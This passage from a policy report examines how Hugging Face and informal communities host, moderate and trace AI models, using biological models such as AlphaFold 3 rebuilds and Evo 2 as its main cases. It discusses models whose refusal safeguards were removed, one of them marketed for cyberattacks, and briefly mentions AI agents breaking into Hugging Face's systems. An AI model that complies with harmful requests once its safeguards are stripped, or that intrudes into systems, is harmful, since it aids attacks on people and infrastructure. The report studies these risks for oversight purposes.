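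The annotators answered seven questions about each model, none of which concerned risk, so their results show how often developers disclose data but not how often they discuss misuse. A developer who doesn't disclose data can hardly be relied on to discuss misuse. For a biological model, data disclosure also matters for assessing misuse, because an outsider who doesn't know what was in the training set can't confirm that the developer left out hazardous sequences.

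### What an account requires

Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) require anyone opening an account to be at least 13 and to provide an email address, a password, a username and a full name. This information must be "accurate and valid". The rules still appear to be in force. ConductAtlas, which archives websites' legal terms, found the 2022 version in place in May 2026 and had recorded no change by late October.

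Hugging Face's account rules do not mention an identity document or any other check on a user's name. A user who gives a false name breaks the terms, and the company may close the account if someone notices. The requirement to give a real name is unlikely to be much of an obstacle to someone who intends to do something much worse. It does more to identify honest users, who mostly give the company their real names, which their public profiles may not show.

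Users can also set up an organisation, which has its own page and can have many members. The terms define an organisation as a workspace for "a legal entity and/or several Users", so three friends can create one without registering a legal entity. Whoever sets it up declares that they have authority to act for it. If a page carries the name of a university, an overseer would do well to ask the university whether it knows about the account.

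Under Hugging Face's terms, anyone who makes a repository public gives every other user a perpetual and irrevocable licence to copy and modify its contents, although any licence the uploader attaches still applies. A developer who later deletes the page can't simply withdraw that permission from people who already have the files.

### Who learns about the people who download

Anyone on the internet can access public repositories. A developer who wants to know who is using a model can gate it, so that users must request access. Longpre and colleagues explain that users often only have to agree to share their username and email address with the developer, though some developers require more information or acceptance of particular terms. Datasets can be gated in the same way. Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* specifies that access is granted to individual users and not to whole organisations,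 so each member of a team must request it separately.

A gate could be a simple form of managed access. A careful developer of a biological model could ask for an institutional email address and a description of the planned research, then turn down anyone who gave a poor answer. But the information goes to the developer, not to the public or any regulator, and the developer may lack the time or skill to check it.

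A pseudonymous developer who gates a model can require the names and employers of everyone who wants it without revealing their own name or employer. Gates are rare. Gated models had about 3.6% of downloads in 2025, and they include major company releases such as Meta's Llama language models, so the figure is not evidence that individual developers gate their models.

### What the company could find out

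Visitors to a model's page see a username, the files, the dates of changes and whatever the developer chose to add. Hugging Face's privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, also allows the company to record each user's IP address, the date and location of each session, and the type of device, operating system and browser. Anyone who buys a paid service also provides payment details. The company could use these records to see that two accounts log in from the same place on the same kind of computer, or that a pseudonymous account pays with a card in a real name.

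Hugging Face also reserves the right to access private repositories without the user's consent for purposes such as keeping the service secure or meeting a legal obligation, according to an extract of its policy published by ConductAtlas. If an informal community keeps its unfinished models in a private repository, the public can't see them, but the company can still inspect them for those purposes.

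The download logs may be just as revealing. Longpre and colleagues could count one download per user per day only because Hugging Face has some way of telling users apart. In principle, the company might be able to list the accounts or addresses that downloaded a particular model, which no outsider can do. The study does not make clear how long the company keeps such detailed records. The researchers had better access to the company's data than any other study, but they worked with anonymised counts and neither saw nor kept anything that identified a person, so their work does not show who owns the accounts.

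These records may not identify an uploader, because an email address can be a throwaway and an IP address may lead to a university library or to a service that hides the user's location. They are most likely to identify people who have made no effort to hide. That probably includes most developers who have built something risky without realising it, so the records would often be enough for an overseer who wants to warn them.

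Most overseers can't access the records, however. ConductAtlas' *Government and Legal Disclosure* summarises the policy as allowing the company to share user data with government authorities. A police force that already suspects a particular account can ask for that account's data. A research funder or a university safety committee would normally have to write to the developer through the site, and the developer may not reply. The company has no particular reason to examine one account among 18 million until somebody complains.

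Hugging Face may have deleted an uploader's records by the time an investigator looks for them. Users can close their accounts at any time, and the company promises to make reasonable efforts to delete their information and repositories within 90 days. It may keep information that it needs for legal or regulatory reasons, but it doesn't promise to keep anything for a future investigation. An investigator who first hears of a model a year after its uploader left could find copies on a dozen other pages but no record of who posted the original.

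## Civitai and Hugging Face: what happens when a site removes models

In May 2025 Civitai announced that it would delete every image-generation model made to reproduce a real person. By July, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The models were unrelated to biology, but the re-uploading shows how an informal community can respond when a hosting site bans a kind of model as too harmful.

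### How the banned models moved

Civitai, a company in Boise, Idaho, had fewer than ten reported employees in 2023, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024), a study of how hosting sites decide what to remove. Many of the image-generator add-ons its users shared reproduced a particular woman's likeness, usually a celebrity's, and people combined them with pornographic models to make fake nude pictures of her. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable deepfake models, most of them on Civitai.

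Civitai banned sexual images of real people in 2023 but kept the models that could make them. A human moderator reviewed new images from such a model only if the uploader had marked it as representing a real person, which someone making fake pornography had little reason to do.

Payment processors, the companies that handle card payments, pressed Civitai to go further because they didn't want their names connected with this material. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes what followed. Early in May, Civitai indicated that it would have to change its rules, and users started organising an archive on Discord before the company announced the ban. The announcement gave uploaders "a short period of time" before the models disappeared, and the archivists sped up. They downloaded models from Civitai and uploaded them to Hugging Face, and some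 shared a program, also hosted on Hugging Face, that moved models in batches. Two months later the Discord channel had hundreds of members, who were still finding and uploading deleted models.

The copies had names like "Test model", so visitors to Hugging Face could not tell what they were for or find them by searching for a celebrity's name. The archivists therefore built a separate website where people could look up a deleted model, see sample images and follow a link to a copy. The 404 Media reporter found the copies through this website, with help from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich. Wagner and Cetinic had collected data from Civitai and supplied a spreadsheet of the deleted models. It included each file's hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that is the same for identical files.

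### What the archivists could and couldn't do

Unlike EleutherAI's volunteers, who needed donated processors, the archivists needed only storage, which Hugging Face provides for free, and a few people who could write simple software. They divided the work into finding, copying and indexing, and had results within weeks. The reporting mentions no legal entity or officers, so a person depicted in one of the models could have contacted only the administrators of a chat channel.

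The archive was far from complete, however. Wagner and Cetinic's data showed that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so the 5,000 copies 404 Media found are at most a tenth of the total. Many others probably survive on private hard drives or other sites, and 404 Media may have missed some on Hugging Face. Still, the ban made most of these models harder to get for anyone who had not already saved them.

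Civitai announced the ban in advance, which also gave the archivists time to prepare. A site that wants to remove a dangerous biological model would do better to give no notice. Even then, some users may already have made copies as a precaution. Gorwa and Veale quote a Civitai user who reacted to the stricter rules of 2023 by spending an hour downloading every celebrity model on a list of favourites.

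Some developers want to stop depending on hosting sites. AI-Radar describes a 2026 network that passes weights directly between users' computers. Its developers built it because they feared that governments would restrict certain models. File-sharing networks already distribute models this way when enough people want them. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model only to researchers, but it was soon available on a file-sharing network. A protein model that interests only forty laboratories is less likely to attract volunteers to keep sharing it, though one person with a copy could upload it again.

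### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face did not reply to 404 Media's questions. More than a week after that article, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the models were still online. One of them was explicitly for sexual content and used a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. A company spokeswoman said the team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked people to report any they knew of.

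Transformer then sent Hugging Face the addresses of all the models it had reviewed. The company removed only some of them. It did not ban the few accounts that had uploaded much of the material, although one of them mentioned the archive in its public profile. A brief further search turned up many more such models from the same accounts.

Hugging Face seems to have treated each address as a separate complaint. It could also have automatically compared the hashes of the files it hosted with those of the deleted files, which were in the Zurich spreadsheet. This would have found only exact copies, because even a trivial change to a file gives it a new hash.

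The company may also have been unsure what its rules required. 404 Media found no rule that expressly forbade models of real people. Two of the copied models depicted Vladimir Putin, and someone might want to use those for satire.

### Written rules and public reports

Hugging Face had no content policy until a controversy in 2022. A YouTuber had fine-tuned EleutherAI's GPT-J on posts from a notoriously hateful 4chan board, had the model post there more than 30,000 times, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. According to Gorwa and Veale, the company's chief executive first said the model could stay if its creator added warnings and disabled the feature that let visitors try it on the page. Staff later blocked access entirely, and one of them explained that they "couldn't identify a licensing / gating mechanism" that would restrict the model to research.

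The company published content rules that August and rewrote them in June 2023. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) makes consent the core value and says staff will intervene in disputes between users and developers "only when necessary". Enforcement mostly begins with user reports. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, users who report a model choose a reason (ethical issue, legal issue, not working, or other) and write a description. The site then opens a public discussion.

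Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, also from 2023, asks developers to make reasonable efforts to answer these reports. It lists several measures the company considers when users flag a model as high risk:

- showing the model less prominently in feeds and in the list of trending models
- asking the developer to gate it
- asking the developer to make it private
- disabling access

Developers can also add a label that makes visitors click through a warning. The current policy lets the company suspend or close accounts. ConductAtlas notes that users can challenge a decision by email or through a certified dispute body.

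A public discussion works well for most complaints. If a dataset contains someone's home address, the developer can apologise and fix it. But a biologist who publicly explained why a protein model was dangerous would be telling every reader which model to download while it was still online. A biologist should instead use the safety email address that the Hugging Face spokeswoman mentioned, but the instructions for reporting a model don't include it.

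### Whether the rules cover biology

Gorwa and Veale reproduce the list of restricted content as it stood in August 2023. The list prohibits content that promotes "high-risk activities", such as weapons development, gambling, plagiarism and fake medicines. It does not mention biological weapons or biological models.

ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* quotes passages of the current policy that prohibit, among other things, terrorist content and content that harms individuals or groups. These passages don't mention biology either, but the quotation omits parts of the list, so the weapons clause may still be in the policy. Another clause allows the company to moderate further types of content as machine learning advances. Hugging Face could therefore remove a dangerous biological model under its existing rules, but a developer who reads the quoted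 passages would not learn what would make such a model unacceptable.

In November 2025 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns. Before uploading a model, account holders must now take steps to reduce the risk that others will use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Hugging Face must enforce this rule when it learns of a breach, or risk a fine under Australian law. A similarly specific duty for biological models would at least make the developer consider misuse before release. That duty would be harder to enforce, because most developers of protein models have no agreed list of steps to follow.

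### Models with their safeguards removed

The current policy is clearer on hacking. According to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, it bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content meant to generate malicious code.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, looked at how the company applies this rule. In July 2026 the site had more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed. In early October Hugging Face took down one whose name advertised it for offensive cyberattacks. The pseudonymous account that uploaded it kept several other models advertised as unrestricted, and updated one of them a few days before the article appeared in November. Other accounts offered models for the same purpose, and the creators of one claimed it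 had produced working ransomware in tests. The company didn't explain why it had removed one model and left the others.

The 6,500 models are roughly 0.2% of those on the site. The count is based on labels, so it probably includes many compressed copies of the same few models, and it omits any altered model whose uploader didn't use one of these words. The labels also don't show what a model can do, since a small model that answers every question may answer most of them badly.

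The wording of the rule explains part of the inconsistency. It covers content designed for attacks, and removing a model's safeguards doesn't prove that the developer had attacks in mind. The developer of the model that Hugging Face took down had put its purpose in its name. With a neutral name, it would have been harder to show that the same file broke the rule. That doesn't explain why other models openly marketed for attacks stayed up. Perhaps someone complained only about the one that was removed. Hugging Face has also been inconsistent about less dangerous models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that in 2023 the site removed models that imitated Xi singing but left up similar ones of Joe Biden.

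These altered models matter for biology because a language model that refuses nothing will try to answer questions about pathogens. The laboratory trial with novices found no clear advantage from such models, but it used models from mid-2025. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November 2026 that open-weight models were "getting almost as good" as the most advanced ones. Stokel-Walker also cites tests by Anthropic in which a recent open-weight model developed working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed.

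Searching for labels like "uncensored" won't find dangerous models trained on biological data. A protein model has no refusals to remove, so nobody would have a reason to call it that.

### The case for keeping them online

The developer of one program for removing safeguards calls them "censorship" and told Stokel-Walker that removing them only turns a model into "an answering machine". He also says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and the claim comes without figures on who downloads these models. But Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey who worries about the models' spread, agrees that professionals can use them to investigate weaknesses.

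Hugging Face had this problem itself in 2026, when AI agents broke into its systems. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* describes how the company had to switch away from commercial models to read the logs of the attack. Defenders have to examine hostile code, and a model that treats every such request as suspicious is little help to them. This is a good argument for letting defenders run models on their own machines, but a weaker one for offering everybody a model that refuses nothing, because the provider could ask an organisation with a security team to identify itself first.

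Woodward acknowledges that determined criminals can remove the safeguards themselves. Taking down ready-made versions would therefore mainly stop people with less skill or patience. He thinks that distributing these versions to everyone still makes a difference. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse requests, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He would like researchers to look for ways to customise models while leaving some safeguards in place.

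The defenders' argument is weaker for biology in one respect. A developer can distribute a fix for a browser flaw within days of a security researcher reporting it, but nobody can fix a flaw in human immunity that quickly. Still, researchers who work on vaccines or test models for biological risk also need direct answers about pathogens, and a refusal can delay their work too.

### Why a moderator can't judge a model by looking at it

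Gorwa and Veale argue that a model is harder to moderate than a photograph or a post because it is both content and a tool. It is content because it can store material from its training data, as GPT-J does, having memorised at least 1% of its training text. A model can also combine facts from many sources into something that appears in none of them, such as a profile of a private person. A moderator who opens the file sees only numbers, and may not know what data the developer used to train the model.

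A model is also a tool that people can use in ways its developer never considered. Gorwa and Veale distinguish three grounds on which a moderator could act. Intended use is the easiest to assess, because the moderator can infer it from the model's name and card. Acting on actual misuse requires evidence of what people have done with the model, usually somewhere else. Acting on potential misuse requires predicting what people could do with it and how much harm would follow. Hugging Face's 2023 rules mix these grounds, since some ban content "designed" for a purpose and others ban content that people have used for it.

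The Civitai archivists avoided a judgement based on intended use by giving their copies dull names. Dull names would also defeat one of Gorwa and Veale's suggestions, searching model cards for suspicious words. Gorwa and Veale also suggest automatic classifiers that flag models for review, and staff who actively look for harmful ones. Those staff would have had a better chance of finding the copies in 2025, because they could have joined the Discord channel or used the archivists' website, as the reporter did.

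GitHub has tried to avoid judging tools by what they could do. In 2021 it removed code that showed how to exploit flaws in Microsoft's email software. Security researchers objected, since they routinely publish such code once a fix is available, and some noted that Microsoft owns GitHub. After consulting users, GitHub adopted a narrower rule aimed at attackers who use its servers to deliver malicious software during an attack. The rule works because GitHub can observe that kind of misuse, whereas a site that hosts a biological model can't see how someone uses it after downloading it to a home computer.

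### Why biological models are harder still

In June 2026 the research organisation AI Forensics tested nine models behind prominent image-editing tools on Hugging Face. It gave each model a computer-generated picture of a person and asked for the same person topless. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that seven produced the requested image. The test took one short instruction, and anyone could see the result. By August the organisation had built a prototype that ran such tests automatically.

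No comparable test exists for a protein model. Its output might be a string of 300 letters, and a moderator can't tell by reading it whether the protein would work, let alone whether it would make a virus more dangerous. A specialist can compare the string with known sequences or use other models to predict the protein's properties, but certainty may require laboratory experiments. For the most worrying abilities, those experiments could themselves be dangerous.

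Investigators of child abuse images have a related problem, since they must not test a suspicious model by generating the illegal images it may have learned to make. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes examining the model's internal workings instead, though its authors have yet to test the full approach in controlled experiments. A similar method might help with biological models if it could reveal training on hazardous sequences, but it wouldn't show how well the model could use them.

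Moderators also depend heavily on complaints, and fake nude pictures have identifiable victims. A woman who discovers a model of herself can report it, speak to a journalist or write to a politician. Officials responded quickly to the AI Forensics findings. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's high commissioner for children referred them to the European Commission and two French authorities. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter asking Hugging Face how it reviewed such tools before they became public. Yet Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that only 3% of the tools had any moderation. If so many tools escape moderation when the harm is obvious and people complain, a site is unlikely to notice a model whose harm only a specialist would recognise.

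A biological model has no such victims before a disaster. If someone used one to help design a pathogen, the people who fell ill would have no way of knowing that a model was involved, and investigators might never find out. A moderator who waits for evidence of actual misuse would act far too late. The developer's stated intentions also help little, because a developer who writes that a model is for vaccine research is very probably telling the truth. The moderator therefore has to judge the potential for misuse, which Gorwa and Veale consider among the hardest grounds for a hosting site to assess.

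A site as large as Hugging Face can be scanned in full. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 26 November 2026 a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public models on the site for hidden malicious software. The scan found five infected repositories, which had 2,428 downloads in total, and Hugging Face disabled them. A scan cannot detect a biological ability the way it detects malicious software, because biological abilities have no known signature. But it could probably pick out many of the models that work with protein or DNA sequences, since the files posted with a model often list the symbols it accepts. Hugging Face would then need biologists to decide which of those models to test, and a rule about what result would justify removing one.

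## AlphaFold 3: a restricted biology model rebuilt by outsiders

Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 but did not release the weights, so people could not copy it as they could the models that Civitai banned. By November, a group of PhD students had published an open model of about the same quality.

### What AlphaFold 3 predicts

AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and the small molecules used in many drugs. A researcher might enter a protein's sequence and the chemical structure of a possible drug to predict where the drug would attach.

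*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that works in two main stages. The model first estimates how each part of the complex relates to every other part, partly by comparing the protein with related sequences. It then starts from a random cloud of atoms and shifts them step by step until they form a plausible structure. It produces several candidates and ranks them by a confidence score.

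The model learned mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive of about 200,000 structures that scientists have worked out by experiment. DeepMind added predictions from older versions of AlphaFold to the training data.

AlphaFold 3 predicts structures from sequences the user supplies and does not invent proteins. Its abilities are therefore fairly different from those that Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to test first, although protein designers do use structure predictors.

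### A paper without code

*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024 with pseudocode, an outline of the algorithms that computers can't run, but without the code itself. Scientists outside DeepMind and its sister company, Isomorphic Labs, had to use a free website, where they could run ten predictions a day for non-commercial purposes and couldn't enter their own drug molecules. Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI science, said the company wanted scientists to benefit while "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery" (quoted in Johnson, 2024, *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source*).

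Roland Dunbrack, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, had repeatedly asked for the code but never received it. On 14 May he and other researchers sent the journal a letter of protest. According to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, they complained that nobody could properly check the paper's claims, and predicted that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. GEN, a biotechnology magazine, reports that the letter had more than 1,000 signatures by the end of the month. DeepMind doubled the daily limit to 20 predictions and promised to release the model for academic use within six months. A daily limit is easy to get around by using several accounts. One Retraction Watch reader calculated that a dozen students with accounts could predict about 7,000 structures a month.

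*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, responded that the journal considers several factors when authors withhold code, including biosecurity. *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024) describes how DeepMind consulted more than 50 experts, in fields from virology to national security, and had an internal safety council review the results. DeepMind concluded that it could safely release AlphaFold 3 because the model did not materially raise the risk compared with available structure predictors. The website would block a small number of viral protein sequences, mainly to test filters for more powerful future models. Johnson points out that DeepMind never gave biosecurity as its reason for withholding the code.

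### Weights on request

DeepMind released the code on 11 November 2024 and began giving the weights to academics who asked for them, according to an update to Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* (2024). Applicants give their full name, country, work email address, and the name and website of a non-commercial organisation on Google DeepMind's form, *AlphaFold 3*. Hugging Face checks none of these details when someone opens an account. Each copy of the weights contains an identifier unique to the request, so Google could probably trace a leaked file to the person who received it. Recipients may not share the weights outside their organisation or use the model's output to train a similar model.

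Google DeepMind has since put the code under a licence that allows commercial use, but it still gives out the weights at its discretion and under separate terms.

Researchers with the weights can run the model on their own machines, without the website's filter or daily limit. For *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, Pazienza (2026) ran AlphaFold 3 nearly 21,000 times on rented computers to test whether different chips give the same prediction. The website later allowed 30 predictions a day, according to *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins*. At that rate, the experiment would have taken almost two years.

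### lucidrains

By then several groups had spent months rebuilding AlphaFold 3 from the paper. Phil Wang (lucidrains), who had helped start EleutherAI's rebuild of AlphaFold 2, led one of the least formal efforts. Wang translated the pseudocode into a program that anyone could download from PyPI, a site for sharing Python software.

Wang's name is public, but the download page, PyPI's *Alphafold 3*, does not give it. An overseer starting there would have to go to the project's code repository to find Wang's handle, then look elsewhere for the name. Wang was at least easy to contact. An early version of the page mentions "a fair number of emails" and invites readers to a chat channel.

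It would be harder to identify everyone who helped. On the page, Wang thanks people by first name or handle, among them Joseph, Heng, xluo233 and "Tom (from the Discord channel)". Some of them did a lot of the work. Somebody called Alex wrote most of the code that prepares the training data, and xluo233 contributed the part that ranks the candidate structures. Wang also thanks the organisation behind PyTorch, the software the program runs on, for "the opportunity to open source this work", which may refer to financial support.

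The project provides code and about 148,000 prepared structures to train on, but the page offers no trained weights, so the program can't predict anything useful until someone pays to train it. beam's *lucidrains/alphafold3-pytorch*, an automatic profile of the repository, lists 17 contributors and a last code change eight months earlier, and classes the project as "dying".

### Ligo Biosciences

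Ligo Biosciences, a start-up that wants to design enzymes for making chemicals, did train a model. Its founders announced it on the forum Hacker News, in a *Show HN* post by EdHarris. They had seen how useful AlphaFold 2 was for protein design, and thought nobody else was rebuilding AlphaFold 3 fast enough. They called the open release "a nice side quest". Y Combinator, which invests in young companies, supplied the computing power.

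Translating the pseudocode took more reverse engineering than Ligo's developers had expected, partly because some of it looked wrong. Ligo's *AlphaFold3 Open-Source Implementation* suggests that DeepMind typed a multiplication where one formula needed an addition. The developers fixed what they could and reused parts of an open rebuild of AlphaFold 2. They showed a sample structure from a version trained for only ten hours on eight processors.

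Ligo's release handled only single protein chains, which AlphaFold 2 could already handle. The founders promised to add support for drugs and DNA once they had trained the model on them. When DeepMind published its own code in November, BiopharmaTrend's *AlphaFold3 Goes Open Source* still described Ligo's version as having partial capabilities.

### Boltz-1

Larger companies also rebuilt the model. Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024, though its web server had restrictions similar to DeepMind's. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, produced its own version.

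MIT News describes Boltz-1 as the first fully open model to match AlphaFold 3. Two MIT graduate students, Jeremy Wohlwend and Gabriele Corso, led the work with Saro Passaro, a research affiliate. All three belonged to the MIT Jameel Clinic, a centre for machine learning in health. The clinic says a team of PhD students developed the model in four months with advice from MIT professors.

They published a preprint on 20 November 2024, nine days after DeepMind released its code, so they must have done most of the work without it. The researchers who wrote to *Nature* were right that a rebuild would take months, but they may have been too pessimistic about its quality.

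The team released an improved version, Boltz-2, in June 2025. Boltz has since become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. It says it will keep its models open and earn money from services such as adapting them to a customer's data.

### OpenFold

The OpenFold consortium took much longer. Mohammed AlQuraishi, now a professor at Columbia University, founded it with two colleagues in 2021 to rebuild AlphaFold 2. His group was working on AlphaFold 3 by June 2024 but did not release a preview of OpenFold3 until 28 October 2025.

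A founder of Ligo told Hacker News readers that all of DeepMind's training data was public. The experimental structures were public, but DeepMind had also trained on tens of millions of AlphaFold 2 predictions and on huge tables that line up related protein sequences. OpenFold had to compute these again. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that the project used about $17 million of donated computing, and that AlQuraishi puts the cost of the dataset at around $15 million. Boltz-1 got close to AlphaFold 3 in four months, much faster than OpenFold, but OpenFold was aiming for an exact reproduction.

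Drug companies help fund OpenFold because they don't want to depend on Google. In return they get early access to the models and a vote on research priorities. Understanding AI suggests a 37-way split of the $17 million, which comes to less than half a million dollars each. The consortium belongs to a software foundation. Woody Sherman, who founded the drug company Psivant Therapeutics, chairs the consortium's executive committee. He told Science News (*The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*) that some differences from AlphaFold 3 remain, because DeepMind's developers made small technical choices that they never wrote down.

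OpenFold publishes its training data and code as well as its weights, which makes it easier for others to train their own versions. Five drug companies have begun to do this with structures from their private libraries. Each company trains the model on its own premises, and Apheris, a firm in Berlin, combines the results without seeing the structures. Only the participating companies will be able to use the combined model, so an overseer would not find it by searching hosting sites but could ask Apheris about it.

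### Open models in 2026

AlphaFold 3 still predicts protein structures better than Boltz, according to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), although the Boltz models have useful features that it lacks. Researchers can also choose from several newer open models, all from named organisations. Rosetta Commons' *AtomWorks & RosettaFold3 (in Foundry) now open-source on GitHub* (2025) announced one from a network of academic laboratories. Biohub (2026), a research organisation, followed with ESMFold2 in May, and Colbert's *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (2026) reported another in August.

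DeepMind's terms still restrain people who get AlphaFold 3's weights through its official process. *Blitz* (2026) describes a way to make both AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 run faster. Its developers, who got DeepMind's weights through that process, won't distribute the faster AlphaFold 3, but they intend to release the faster Boltz-2 to everybody. Someone who doesn't want to fill in DeepMind's form can therefore use Boltz-2 instead. DeepMind has a list of the people who received AlphaFold 3's weights, but overseers have no such list for the open models.

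### Whom an overseer could have consulted

OpenFold would have been the easiest to consult about biological risk. A regulator or biosecurity expert could have written to AlQuraishi, the executive committee or Columbia at any time in the more than a year before the preview came out. The drug companies also had a say in the project, and they employ people who understand pathogens. The MIT students had academic advisers. Ligo had an email address and an investor, though a start-up in a hurry to launch might not have welcomed a long review.

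Wang could have replied to an email within the hour, but nobody else had a duty to reply if Wang didn't, and no committee or employer could have delayed the release. A warning would have reached xluo233 and the other helpers only if Wang had passed it on.

DeepMind documented its consultation, and there is little sign that the rebuilders held one. Wang's download page and Ligo's launch post and code description don't mention biosecurity. The accounts of OpenFold in Understanding AI and Science News don't mention it either, although a journalist could easily leave out a routine review. It is unclear whether anyone at MIT assessed Boltz-1. OpenBioML left no public record of a review.

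The rebuilders had a reasonable excuse because DeepMind's experts had already found AlphaFold 3 safe to release, and a copy that performs no better should be no more dangerous. This excuse weakens as the open models gain abilities that AlphaFold 3 lacked in 2024. It also doesn't cover versions that other people train on new data, and Griffin and colleagues had no reason to assess those versions.

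### How long a restriction lasts

DeepMind withheld the weights of AlphaFold 3 but described the method in detail, and anyone could download the experimental structures. With that information and data available, a small team of skilled students built a comparable model in about four months. A developer who publishes that much about a biological model should expect restrictions on its weights to hold for only months, at least if many experts want the model.

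Johnson thinks a developer with real safety concerns should publish the code and withhold parts of the model, as DeepMind did in 2023 with AlphaMissense, which helps researchers understand rare genetic diseases. Others could then rebuild the model and check it, but the time and expense would keep bad actors from copying it quickly. The MIT team had only pseudocode for most of its project, which is less than Johnson wants developers to publish. The delay may therefore be shorter than Johnson hopes, though few people with bad intentions have a team like MIT's.

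However, AlphaFold 3 is a poor test of a restriction made for safety. DeepMind's stated reason for restricting the model was commercial, and it had judged the model safe, so scientists saw nothing irresponsible in rebuilding it. Drug companies also had a financial reason to pay for the work. If DeepMind had withheld a model because it could help make a virus more contagious, many of the same people would probably have refused to work on a copy, and their universities and donors might have stopped the others. DeepMind could also have left out the pseudocode, and *Nature* would have had good reason to allow that.

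Nearly everyone who led a rebuild of AlphaFold 3 was easy to identify, so the case gives little support to the fear that unknown people will build such models. Companies, a university and a consortium produced the working models, while Wang's informal group published a program that still needed expensive training. But anyone with enough computing power could download that program and train it in private without Wang or DeepMind knowing.

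## Evo 2: what its developer can control after release

DeepMind restricted AlphaFold 3 by holding back the weights. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Palo Alto, instead left certain viruses out of the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, and then published the weights, data and code. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of biological models, lists Evo 2 as one of the few, excluding general language models, whose developers reported assessing the risks before release.

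### A model of DNA

Arc built Evo 2 with Nvidia, the chipmaker that is now buying Hugging Face, and with scientists from Stanford and two University of California campuses. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), the team trained it on more than 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from over 128,000 genomes, using more than 2,000 Nvidia processors for several months. The largest version has 40 billion weights, and Arc also offers versions with 7 billion and 1 billion.

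Evo 2 learns by predicting the next letter of DNA, much as a language model learns by predicting the next word. A researcher can use it to score a mutated gene against the normal one, or to generate the rest of a sequence from its start. In a test on BRCA1, a gene associated with breast cancer, it distinguished harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones with over 90% accuracy.

Arc wanted other people to modify the model. Its chief technology officer, Dave Burke, compared Evo 2 to the kernel of an operating system, the core on which all the other software runs. Arc's own researchers have adapted it to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of the 285 designs they tested worked. Doctors might one day use such viruses against infections that resist antibiotics.

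### What Arc left out

The team excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi, from the training data but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a professor of medicine at Stanford, and members of her laboratory advised on safety. Jassi Pannu, who led the work on which abilities evaluators should test first, also co-wrote the Evo 2 paper.

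Arc then measured the effect of the exclusion, and Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, an update that accompanied the model's publication in *Nature* in 2026, reports that the model is worse at predicting the DNA of human viruses and at related tasks. When testers had it generate proteins from disease-causing viruses, the results were "effectively random". *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) also describes Evo 2 as poor at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect people. That assessment is based on the Evo 2 team's own results, and Hernandez-Boussard and Pannu are among the paper's co-authors, so it isn't independent confirmation. The paper does cite a similar finding for ESM3, a protein model that became noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses after its developers left out viral proteins.

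The exclusion makes Evo 2 less useful to a scientist who wants to know how influenza might evolve than to one who studies wheat. Arc accepted this limitation for all users because it wanted to deny the ability to a few of them.

Data exclusion doesn't always work this well. Casper and colleagues reviewed attempts to filter language models' training text. Several teams greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats, but one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering seems more durable when developers remove an entire field rather than a narrow topic. It is much less useful if the model can look up the missing material later. Sorting genomes by organism, as Arc did, is probably simpler than deciding whether a web page is dangerous.

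Later research has found that training a released model further can partly undo data exclusion, and Chan and colleagues conclude that exclusion alone is not a sufficient safeguard. Arc's measurements therefore describe the files that Arc posted and may not hold for versions that others have changed.

### What Arc can still see

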